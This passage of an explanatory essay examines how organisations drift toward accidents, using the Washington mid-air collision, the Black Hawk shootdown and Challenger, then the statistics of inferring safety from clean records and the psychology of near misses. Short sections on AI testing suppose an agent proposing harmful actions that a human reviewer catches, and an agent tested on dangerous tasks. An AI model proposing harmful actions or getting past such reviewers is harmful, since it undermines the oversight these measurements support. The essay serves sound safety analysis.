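PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, had its own pilots' reports and some shared industry data, which arrived three to six months late, but it did not have the FAA's radar counts. It regarded the airport as complex but worried mainly about aircraft straying onto the wrong runway or taxiway, and it had given crews a map of trouble spots on the ground. This work was useful, but it is also a fair example of Turner's decoy.

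Of the organisations involved, the Army knew the least. Its near-miss database held 24 events from October 2019 to February 2025, none of them near the airport. It did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes because the programme for doing so, which the Defense Department required, had no funding. It also did not take part in the FAA's data-sharing scheme with airlines. Helicopter pilots could set off a collision alarm in an airliner's cockpit and never find out. The safety officer of one Army helicopter company told investigators, "Usually I've had a pretty easy job here." He spent about 80% of his time on workplace health and had filed only one near-miss report, which was about a bird.

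Airliners carry a system that orders the crew to climb or descend when a collision looks likely. It gave such orders on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally, but the lower rate was little evidence that Route 4 was safe. The system withholds these orders below 900 feet during a descent, because it would otherwise give too many false alarms, and the most dangerous part of Route 4 was well below that height.

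Some controllers at the airport did understand the danger. They formed a working group on helicopters in 2013, after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided close to where the 2025 accident happened. Former members told the NTSB that they had asked to move Route 4 east, over a motorway, and had raised the idea again in later years. One remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. The NTSB found no written record of the requests or any reply, so the account of them depends on what people remembered after the crash.

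In 2022 the group made a more modest proposal, which was to mark three "hotspots" on the chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided, to make pilots more careful. The FAA's charting office turned this down because "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement" and did not belong on that type of chart. Turner would probably have recognised this response, in which officials judged a warning by whether it fitted a category. The office did accept the group's proposals to move helicopter zones in response to noise complaints.

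An annual review could also have caught the problem. The FAA's own rules required one for every helicopter chart, but the agency could not produce a record of any review of this one.

Production pressure made it harder to change anything. Controllers normally had to keep an aeroplane and a helicopter at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. Under visual separation, they could waive this minimum if a pilot reported seeing the other aircraft and agreed to stay clear of it. Without visual separation, they would often have had to make helicopters wait or send airliners round for another approach. A manager at the tower said that staff would "just make it work", and that this attitude had become normal.

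Controllers at the tower told investigators that they felt comfortable reporting safety concerns, but a retired FAA safety specialist said that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she had suffered retaliation for raising problems.

### From the precipitating event to the readjustment

On the night of the accident, one controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. He asked the jet's crew to switch to runway 33, which would leave more room between arrivals on the main runway. He also told the helicopter crew about the jet, then about 6.5 nautical miles away, but because of poor radio reception they did not hear that it was heading for a different runway. Their instructor pilot reported the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, probably without having picked it out from the other lights.

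About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew again whether they could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds during that instruction, which blocked the words "pass behind". The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, well above the route's maximum height. In one FAA sample, 49% of helicopter flights had exceeded that limit somewhere on the same stretch.

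The NTSB described part of this history as normalisation of deviance. Crews were meant to find an aircraft by eye before asking for visual separation, but an Army instructor admitted that he sometimes answered before seeing the aircraft if he knew it was far away. Nothing bad followed, and the habit spread. The term fits this habit quite well but fits Route 4 less well, because the controllers who knew the route best had not come to accept the danger and had apparently tried for years to move the route. Turner's idea of incubation better explains how a warning could reach an organisation without leading to action.

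The readjustment began quickly. In March 2025 the FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 next to the airport from its charts, and by January 2026 it had decided to remove the whole route. The NTSB issued 50 new recommendations with its final report. The FAA also searched for similar conflicts at other airports with helicopter routes, this time using radar counts. The agency told the NTSB that it had analysed Washington separately, but it had not handed over that analysis by the time the report came out.

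### Rasmussen's invisible boundary

Turner explains why people miss warnings but says less about why danger grows during a quiet period. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who had spent decades studying industrial safety, offered an answer in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He thought researchers paid too much attention to individual errors, and he wanted to know what pushed everyone's behaviour in the same direction.

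His model treats work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. A company that crosses the first goes bankrupt, and staff who cross the second face an unbearable workload. The third is the limit of safe operation, beyond which people may lose control of the process and have an accident.

Inside this space, people have some freedom in how they do a job, and they keep trying small variations. Rasmussen compared these to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. But the variations soon stop being random, because workers discover which ones save effort and managers encourage those that save money. If a maintenance crew tries a slightly different routine every week and keeps only the quicker ones, the routine will be much quicker after a year, even if nobody planned to cut anything. The pressures to save effort and money push work away from exhaustion and bankruptcy,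 and so towards the limit of safe operation.

People notice the three boundaries in different ways. Tired staff complain, and accountants report losses every month. But a crew can work very close to the limit of safe operation without noticing anything unusual, so it has little reason to move back.

### Why layered safeguards make the limit harder to see

A system with several safeguards usually keeps working without one of them, so people may not notice when a safeguard decays. Rasmussen therefore expected such safeguards to "degenerate systematically through time" under steady pressure to cut costs.

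Layers also mean that the safe limit for one person depends on what other people have done. A worker who skips a check may be safe on Monday and in serious danger on Tuesday, because another department has dropped a different safeguard in the meantime. Rasmussen illustrated this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. His diagram traces the accident back through several separate decisions:

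- The shipyard had added equipment, which increased the load.
- Lorries carried excess loads, and there were too many passengers.
- Managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure.
- Managers also put crews under time pressure.

Each decision may have looked reasonable in the department that made it, but nobody could easily see how the decisions combined to make the ship less stable and its crew less careful. Rasmussen argued that a normal variation in one person's behaviour was then enough to cause the disaster, and that if that person had acted differently, another variation would very likely have caused it later.

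This last claim is hard to test because nobody can rerun a ferry company's history. The Washington case offers some support, since different crews had nearly collided in much the same place twelve years earlier. But Rasmussen based his claim about migration largely on court reports from famous disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. Such a sample would leave out companies that faced the same pressure but stopped short of the boundary or moved back from it. The model also can't be used to calculate how fast an organisation is moving towards the boundary or how far away it is.

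It does make one useful prediction, which is that if engineers only widen the safety margin, people will tend to use up the extra room. Rasmussen gave the example of anti-lock brakes, which may lead drivers to go faster. He also expected safety campaigns to work only while someone kept them going, because the pressure to save money and effort never stops.

### Snook and the Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and an Air Force radar plane (AWACS) was in the air to control traffic. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that protected the Kurdish population from Iraqi aircraft. The helicopters were carrying American and allied officers and Kurdish staff to a meeting in the same zone.

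Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational researcher, studied the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He introduced the term practical drift for the way everyday local practice slowly moves away from written procedure. In his account, whether this drift is dangerous depends on how much units need each other at a given moment. A local shortcut affects nobody else while units work independently, but if they suddenly have to act together, each relies on rules that the others may have dropped.

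Snook called the first of his four stages "designed". When the operation began in 1991, planners wrote rules for the worst case, in which fighters, helicopters and controllers would all depend closely on each other. Fighters had to sweep the zone before any other aircraft entered. Inside the zone, aircraft had to switch to a separate radio frequency and change the electronic code that identified them as friendly.

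In the "engineered" stage, the units put these rules into practice and found that they seldom needed them. The helicopters flew low through valleys and landed often, while the fighters patrolled far above. On most days the two had nothing to do with each other, so rules that made sense for a crowded and dangerous sky began to seem like a nuisance.

During the "applied" stage, which lasted for most of the next three years, each unit settled into habits that suited its own job:

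- **The helicopter crews** often entered the zone before the fighters. They had to reach a base just inside the border, and waiting for the morning sweep would have delayed their work.
- **They kept the radio frequency for flights outside the zone.** The fighters used a type of jam-resistant radio that the helicopters lacked, so changing frequency would not have let the crews talk to them in the usual way.
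- **They also kept the identification code for outside the zone.** The crews did not know that they needed a different one, and nobody corrected them.
- **The AWACS crews** gave the helicopters little attention. They were slow, they disappeared from radar behind mountains, and Air Force staff tended to see them as the Army's business.

Staff also changed frequently. New arrivals learned the job from the people already doing it, so they knew only the local practice and had no particular reason to compare it with rules that planners had written years earlier.

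The "failed" stage took a few minutes. The fighter pilots detected two slow aircraft and believed no friendly aircraft could be there, because they were supposed to be the first to enter. They asked the AWACS about the contact, and a controller replied that the area was clear. They sent an electronic query, but the helicopters were using the wrong code. A second, independent identification system should still have worked, and investigators never fully explained why it did not. The fighter pilots could not radio the helicopters, which were on another frequency. They flew past to look, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters, and fired.

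Each unit's practice was sensible as long as the units did not depend on each other. But the fighter pilots relied on rules about entry, codes and radio frequencies that the helicopter crews had not followed for years, and the helicopter crews assumed that the AWACS crew was watching over them.

Practical drift explains why so much came to depend on a visual check lasting a few seconds, but it does not explain everything that went wrong. The check was a separate safeguard, and it failed partly because the pilots flew past quickly and expected to see an enemy. Snook covered this failure and also asked why a whole team of controllers did not step in.

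A similar mismatch existed in Washington. Controllers assumed that a helicopter crew asking for visual separation had already seen the other aircraft, as the rules required, but some crews had got into the habit of asking before they looked. The NTSB pointed out that controllers could therefore underestimate how much help these crews still needed.

### What Dekker added

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, combined several of these ideas in *Drift into Failure* (2011). According to Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, the idea of drift into failure builds on Rasmussen's model of migration. Dekker kept the idea that scarcity and competition push a system toward failure in small steps. He added ideas from complexity theory, which studies systems whose behaviour comes from interactions between their parts. On this view, a system can fail even when every part works as intended,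 so inspecting the parts individually may reveal nothing wrong.

His most useful addition is that the regulators and safety departments who are supposed to prevent drift can end up approving each step of it. They depend on information from the organisations they check, and they often judge a change by the same recent experience as those organisations.

Dekker's main example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in January 2000, killing 88 people. A screw mechanism in the tail had worn out for lack of grease. In 1985 the airline greased it about every 700 flying hours, but by 1996 the interval had grown to about 2,550 hours. The airline extended the permitted interval in several steps, with the regulator's approval, so hardly anyone had to break a rule.

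The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any accident. If every step looks normal and the danger comes from interactions that nobody can see, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. It is also hard for managers to use, because ordinary change and drift look the same from inside the organisation. Dekker's point about regulators is easier to check, because investigators can find out who approved a change and what information they had.

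### How the notions differ

These terms overlap, and people often use them interchangeably, but their differences affect where to look for trouble.

| Notion | What changes | Who could see it | Is a known standard breached? | Is past success the driver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of deviance | What the responsible people judge acceptable | The people responsible, who discuss it openly | Yes | Yes, mainly |
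| Accident incubation | The gap between beliefs about a hazard and the facts | Different people see different pieces, and some may be outsiders | Sometimes | Partly; scattered or misread information matters more |
| Migration to the boundary (Rasmussen) | How close normal work is to the safe limit | People see their own savings but not the limit | Often, but not necessarily | Partly; pressure to save effort and money matters more |
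| Practical drift | How far local practice is from written procedure | Members of the unit, but often not the units relying on it | Yes, though the unit may have forgotten it | Partly; the practice works while units stay independent |
| Drift into failure (Dekker) | How the whole system works, including its regulators | Few people, because each step looks normal | Not necessarily, since regulators may approve each step | Yes, together with scarcity and competition |

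A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. Reminding helicopter crews to look before asking for visual separation would have addressed their lapse in standards, but it would not have moved Route 4 or made the Army aware of the FAA's radar data. Similarly, sharing information does little for a team that already has all the facts and has judged them acceptable, as NASA had with the O-rings.

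### Adaptation or drift?

Erik Hollnagel, who wanted safety researchers to study successes as well as failures, objects to the way people talk about drift. He argues that people always have to adjust written procedures because the procedures cannot cover every situation. They constantly trade thoroughness against efficiency, and the work nearly always goes well because they do. The same kinds of adjustment occasionally end in an accident, and hindsight bias then makes them look reckless. If people can only get work done by adapting procedures, a gap between rules and practice proves very little.

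This objection is largely right about rules. Rasmussen himself wrote that people practically never follow them to the letter, and that operators modify instructions even in nuclear power plants. Civil servants who want to disrupt their own offices can "work to rule". Applying the standard separation distances at all times in Washington would have made more helicopters wait and more aircraft repeat their approaches, adding to the workload of busy controllers.

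But not all adaptations are equally safe. People can ask three questions before an accident to help tell useful adaptation from harmful drift.

When a team adapts a rule that other teams rely on, those teams need to know about the change. In Iraq, the helicopters' early entry into the zone would have been much less dangerous if the fighter pilots had known about it. An adaptation that affects only the team making it needs little announcement.

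Having one controller handle both helicopters and aeroplanes can be a good use of staff on a quiet evening, as long as someone splits the jobs again when traffic builds up. Until 2023, supervisors in the Washington tower had to log when and why they combined or split the positions. The tower then dropped this requirement, and an arrangement that began as a response to light traffic could become the usual one. The NTSB thought the change had probably made it normal to combine the positions without properly considering the risk.

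The hardest and most important question is whether anyone knows how much of the safety margin is left. Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, accepted that competition requires "endless adaptation" and concluded that people therefore need visible indicators of where safe conditions end. Controllers in Washington had no such indicators. Helicopters and airliners came within a mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month, and the FAA had no standard definition of "too close". People could have read that figure as proof of the controllers' skill or as a warning. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and to publish a database of every one.

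## What a run of successes can and cannot prove

A run of good outcomes is evidence of safety. A plant that has operated for twenty years without an explosion is probably safer than one that exploded in its first month. But when failures are rare, even a long clean record is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### How high the failure rate could still be

Suppose a system has the same probability of failing, p, on every run, and one run does not affect the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p makes a long clean record unlikely, so the record counts against it. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. To find the highest value that survives, they set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

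p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n if n is more than about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 such runs the failure rate could still be 1%, and 3,000 such runs are needed to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

Doctors know this shortcut as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when keyhole surgery was spreading and some were reporting series of operations without a death. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 6%, which is far from showing that the operation is safe.

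The Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Lawrence Mulloy cited those flights in the argument over launching Challenger. The 95% upper confidence bound on the loss rate after 24 safe flights is about 11.7%, so the record could not rule out losing one flight in nine. A run of 24 safe flights would happen about 79% of the time if the true rate was 1%, as NASA's working engineers believed, and almost always if it was the managers' 1 in 100,000. The record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely before the first launch should have given the managers' figure a 56% probability after the twenty-fourth.

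Bayesian statisticians start from a prior, a set of beliefs about the failure rate before the first run, and update it with each result. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean runs, the average estimate of the failure rate is then 1/(n + 2), which for the Shuttle is 1 in 26, or 3.8%. Another standard prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives 2%. Neither prior describes what a rocket engineer believed in 1981, since both allow a good chance that most launches would fail. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using real background knowledge, because priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting estimates.

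The rule of three can also overstate the total when people combine several risks, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises it for this compounding pessimism. Suppose a machine has ten parts, and each has passed 300 trials. Adding the ten 1% bounds suggests that the machine could fail 10% of the time. But all ten parts would have to fail at their highest plausible rate, which is extremely unlikely after 3,000 trials without a failure. Together, the trials support a bound of about 1% for the whole machine.

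The opposite mistake is to count only the runs since the last failure. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through any particular 300 runs without a failure. But if the team restarts the count after each failure, the count will eventually reach 300, after about 1,940 runs on average. A factory sign that counts the days since the last accident has the same weakness, unless the factory changed something after the accident.

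AI developers have a related problem, because they test a system, fix what they find and repeatedly decide whether to stop testing. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised an upper bound on the chance that the next run will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. The bound stays valid whenever the developer stops. The mathematics comes from the ecological problem of estimating how likely the next animal catalogued is to belong to a new species. On records of real coding agents, their method gave tighter bounds than a simpler method. The basic form of their method assumes that the test tasks have the same mix as the tasks in real use.

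### Risk can rise throughout a clean record

All these bounds assume a constant failure rate, but drift changes that rate. In a hypothetical plant, the risk of an accident is 0.1% in the first year. After each year without an accident, the staff relax a little more and the risk grows by half.

| Year | True risk that year | Chance of no accident so far | Estimate from the clean record (uniform prior) |
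|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 98.7% | 14% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 95.2% | 10% |
| 11 | 5.8% | 84.0% | 7.7% |

By the eleventh year, the annual risk of an accident is about 58 times what it was at the start, yet about 84% of plants that drifted like this would still have had no accident. The chance of a clean record stays above half until the fifteenth year, when the annual risk is 29%.

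A manager who relied on the record alone would lower the estimate every year while the true risk rose. The estimate starts far too high, because one good year is little evidence, but in the twelfth year the true risk overtakes it. The manager also could not tell this plant from one that had kept its safeguards. A plant that stayed at 0.1% would have a 98.9% chance of eleven clean years, which is less than 1.2 times the drifting plant's chance.

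The growth rate in this example is arbitrary, and real organisations do not drift so evenly. Slower growth would make the period without accidents longer. The general result holds whenever the risk starts very low, because the risk can then grow many times larger before an accident becomes likely.

### What a clean record leaves out

Success with a safeguard in place is weak evidence that a system would be safe without it. Suppose a person reviews every action that an AI agent proposes and stops 90% of the harmful ones. After 3,000 actions without harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of harmful actions that get past the reviewer. The agent could be proposing harmful actions ten times as often, at 1 in 100, which is the rate that would matter without the reviewer. To estimate that rate, the team needs to know how often the reviewer stopped something, but many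 organisations record only accidents.

Even a record of interventions can be hard to interpret. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that can override a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. An analyst has to work out what the car would have done otherwise, usually by simulation. Salako and Muhammad also found that if logs record only that the monitor failed, not whether it braked needlessly or missed a hazard, assessors could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they tried to use the logs cautiously.

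Conditions also change, and only comparable runs count towards n. None of the 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger accident had joints colder than 53°F, so there were no comparable flights for a launch at 31°F. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about software, whose reliability can differ greatly from one user's site to another. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

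A change to the system itself raises the same problem. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only for the tested version of the software. An AI agent given a more capable model may attempt harder tasks and find actions that the old model never tried, so strictly speaking its count of successes starts again from zero. In practice the old record probably still provides some evidence of reliability, but nobody can say how much without knowing what the two models have in common.

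The number of attempts a system gets may also change. Before release, developers may test whether an AI agent could carry out a dangerous task by dividing the task into steps and starting the agent at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what developers can conclude if the agent fails every time. In their example, the agent fails ten times at each of four steps. If any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports a claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent can save its progress after every step, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no better at any step in real use than it was in the test, which the test cannot confirm.

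A count of successes does not show how much safety margin was left. All 24 Shuttle flights before the Challenger accident were successes if success means only that the crew came home. But field joints were damaged on about 30% of the flights that engineers could check, which was often enough to look for a pattern, while no crews had been lost and so there were no losses to analyse. Feynman's objection to the supposed safety factor of three rests on the same distinction between surviving a flight and having margin left.

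### When it pays to drop a check

If success never counted as evidence, nobody could justify removing even a useless safeguard. Checks take time and money, and some do harm, as the high-pressure leak test did to the Shuttle's joints. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) therefore allows for operators to relax restrictions on a new system as monitoring gives them more confidence in it.

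Before a check is dropped, the evidence should show that the failure rate is below the check's break-even point. Suppose a check costs 1 unit per run and catches 90% of failures, and each uncaught failure costs 100,000 units. If the failure rate is p, the check saves an average of 0.9 × 100,000 × p, or 90,000p, units per run. This exceeds the cost of the check when the failure rate is above 1 in 90,000.

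To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1/90,000, the team needs 3/n to be below that figure, where n is the number of clean, comparable runs. That takes about 270,000 runs, or more than five years at 1,000 runs a week. A run is clean only if the check also found nothing. A team that counts only the failures that got past the check will miss nine out of ten, and would need about 2.7 million runs.

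This standard may be too strict. The upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, but a decision about costs should depend on the failure rate the team expects. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds out of caution can backfire when making decisions, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". With a uniform prior, the expected rate falls below 1 in 90,000 after about 90,000 clean runs, a third as many as the upper bound requires. Engineers who have good reason to trust the design may need fewer still. But a hundred clean runs would hardly change the answer under any reasonable method, and teams often relax a check after about that many.

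The calculation also treats a loss of 100,000 as 100,000 times as bad as a loss of 1. A firm should keep the check even at failure rates well below the break-even point if it could not survive the larger loss or if its failures kill people.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

The number of clean runs needed grows in proportion to the reliability claimed, so for the most dangerous systems it soon becomes impractically large. American aviation rules require critical aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini, who studied software reliability, cite a calculation that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

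An observer who begins with no knowledge of a system's failure rate, and sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure, should put the chance of it surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure give even odds of another thousand. Even odds of another billion hours would require a test lasting a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The observer can start with stronger beliefs, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. To expect a million hours after testing for only a thousand, the observer more or less has to have expected a million at the start.

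Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, reached the same conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten.

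Fixing faults during the test does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs bring smaller gains. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can find out whether it has only by running the repaired program for a long time.

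Backups may not solve this problem, because they can fail together. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority, so that at least two versions must fail together to cause harm. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, this will happen only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, probably because some inputs were hard for all the programmers.

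Testing may not reveal this dependence in a more reliable system. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested them for a century would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions failed independently, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

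Systems that rarely have to act and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days by Butler and Finelli's formula. They doubted that many real systems qualify, because systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one, and someone also has to check every answer.

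### Using what engineers know before the test

Littlewood and Strigini's main recommendation was to avoid depending on reliability that nobody can demonstrate. They cited British nuclear guidance that barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed better protection, designers had to add separate safeguards.

Looking back two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held. They denied having set a fixed limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct. They also gave more weight to evidence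 that a simple program might contain no faults, something that repeating a test many times cannot directly show.

The most developed reply is conservative Bayesian inference, which uses what engineers knew before the test without assuming they knew more than they did. Assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, such as "we are 90% sure that the failure rate is below this figure". Many different priors fit such a statement, so the method finds the one that gives the reliability claim the least support and reports that result (*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, 2022).

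An invented example shows how much this method can reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose engineers want to claim, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs. By the rule of three, they need about 3,000 clean runs. If evidence from the design already makes them 90% sure that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 100,000, they need only about 750 in the worst case. If they are only 50% sure, they need almost 3,000. The reduction comes entirely from the earlier evidence, so the method does little for a team that has only its clean record.

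Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the approach to self-driving cars, whose safety would take an impractical number of miles to show by road testing alone. They found that prior knowledge could help substantially if the car's design gave strong reasons to expect safety. That condition is hard to meet for systems based on machine learning, because engineers often cannot explain in detail why such a system works.

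Later research has extended the method to situations where a system or its use changes. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Peter Bishop and colleagues on releasing self-driving cars in stages. A small fleet gathers evidence while the possible harm is limited, and if it operates safely, that evidence supports a larger release. Other researchers have calculated how much of a car's record engineers can carry over after a software update. Their results depend on assumptions that the old record cannot prove, such as that the update made the car safer.

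## How people and organisations respond to near misses and success

The second premise of the argument about drift is that people take good outcomes as evidence that a safeguard mattered less than they had thought. A clean record justifies some extra confidence, so to show that people have made an error, an experiment has to find that their confidence rose more than the evidence supports, or rose for a bad reason.

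### Three theories of what a success means

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *CHALLENGER*, considered what NASA's engineers and managers could have inferred from one safe launch after another. They set out three theories:

1. The chance of success stays the same, whatever happened last time.
2. A success makes the next success less likely, and a failure makes it more likely.
3. A success makes the next success more likely, and a failure makes it less likely.

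Each theory is right in a different situation. The first applies to a system with a known, fixed failure rate, such as Feynman's game of Russian roulette with the cylinder spun before each shot. The second applies to an organisation that relaxes after a success and makes repairs after a failure. The third applies to people who do not know the failure rate, because each success is some evidence that the rate is low.

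People who believe that success makes further success more likely can end up making it less likely, through a process Starbuck and Milliken called fine-tuning. Engineers tend to build in more safety than they expect to need. Managers look for savings, and each success gives them a reason to treat some of that extra safety as waste. Everyone therefore becomes more confident of success while fine-tuning makes it less likely.

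Starbuck and Milliken concluded that fine-tuning continues until a serious failure occurs. That conclusion is too strong, because they studied one disaster and so could not include organisations that stopped in time. The study also leaves open whether people become overconfident after a lucky escape, which is easier to test in an experiment.

### How people judge a lucky escape

The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley began testing this with stories and simulations from space exploration. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they argued that organisations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from near misses, because people count near misses as successes.

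In one experiment, people rated the manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or developed a fault and was saved only by luck. People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure.

The second of these results is clearer evidence of a mistake than the first. In both the near miss and the failure, the manager had overlooked a real fault and only luck made the outcomes differ, so anyone judging the quality of the decisions should have rated the two about equally. The success is harder to compare because no fault came to light, so a reader could reasonably think a little better of that manager.

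In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had students operate a simulated Mars rover. The students chose its operations day by day, using estimates of how badly driving might damage its wheels, and their payment depended on the results. Everyone saw the same failure data, but the group that also read a paragraph about earlier near misses took more risks.

Dillon and Tinsley explain this by separating the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. On their account, the near-miss group felt safer even though it had the same statistics. Their experiment is better evidence of a mistake than most cases from industry, because the researchers controlled what each group knew. If the failure data were reliable, a few earlier escapes should have made almost no difference to how students judged the risk. A student who distrusted the data might have treated the escapes as extra evidence, but a handful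 would justify only a small change.

### "We coped" or "we were nearly hit"

A near miss can also alarm people. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, set out to explain when a near miss leads to complacency and when to action. They defined near misses narrowly, as good outcomes that depended on chance. This excluded last-minute rescues, because skill might have contributed to them. Their scenarios involved a household facing a hurricane, a cruise in the hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm.

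Tinsley and colleagues found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen (a "resilient" near miss) underestimated the danger next time and made riskier choices. People who saw it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss) were more willing to take precautions. For example, a captain whose ship comes through a storm might remember that the hull held, or that a wave nearly broke the bridge windows. Both memories could be accurate, but only the second would encourage the captain to change course next time.

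Signs of harm can lead people to treat a near miss as a warning. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told some participants about an earlier hurricane that had threatened them without doing harm. These participants were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing about earlier storms or people whose near miss came with a conspicuous piece of bad news. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk, so they seem to have taken less care because they expected things to go well.

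This suggests that a team reporting a near miss should describe the harm that almost followed as well as the safe outcome. But this may not be enough. NASA's engineers came to accept charred grease and eroded O-rings, even though these were conspicuous signs of harm. The hurricane experiments measured people's reactions to a single threat, so they cannot show how long a vivid warning keeps its effect when nothing bad follows.

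AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, published an article calling the research "unequivocal" in finding that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them, and comparing precautions to snapping one's fingers to keep elephants away, which always seems to work where there are no elephants. The experiments support the general point, but "unequivocal" is too strong, because Dillon and Tinsley worked on all three of these papers and people may choose differently for an imaginary household or oil rig than for a real one.

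### What a near miss is evidence of

A near miss shows both that the hazard can arise, which is bad news, and that it does not always cause harm, which is good news. Whether people should feel safer afterwards depends on which of these they already knew.

Suppose a plant's engineers think a pressure surge has a 5% chance of happening in any given run, and they give that estimate about as much weight as they would give data from 20 earlier runs. They have no idea whether the vessel would survive a surge, so they put the chance of a rupture in a surge at 50%. The overall risk of a rupture is then 2.5% per run. On the next run there is a surge, and the vessel holds. The engineers should now raise their estimate of the chance of a surge to about 9.5% and lower their estimate of the chance that a surge causes a rupture to 33%, which puts the overall risk at about 3.2% per run. They should trust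 the vessel more than before but still consider the plant more dangerous.

If they had already known from long records that surges happen in 5% of runs, they would have learned only about the vessel from the near miss. Their estimate of the risk would then have fallen to about 1.7%, and feeling safer would have been reasonable.

A hurricane resembles the second case if a house withstands the full force of the wind, because forecasters already know roughly how often storms come and the owner has learned something about the house. If the storm turns away at the last minute, the owner learns nothing about the house because the wind never tested it. Tinsley and colleagues chose outcomes that depended on chance, which made it harder to defend the extra confidence as learning.

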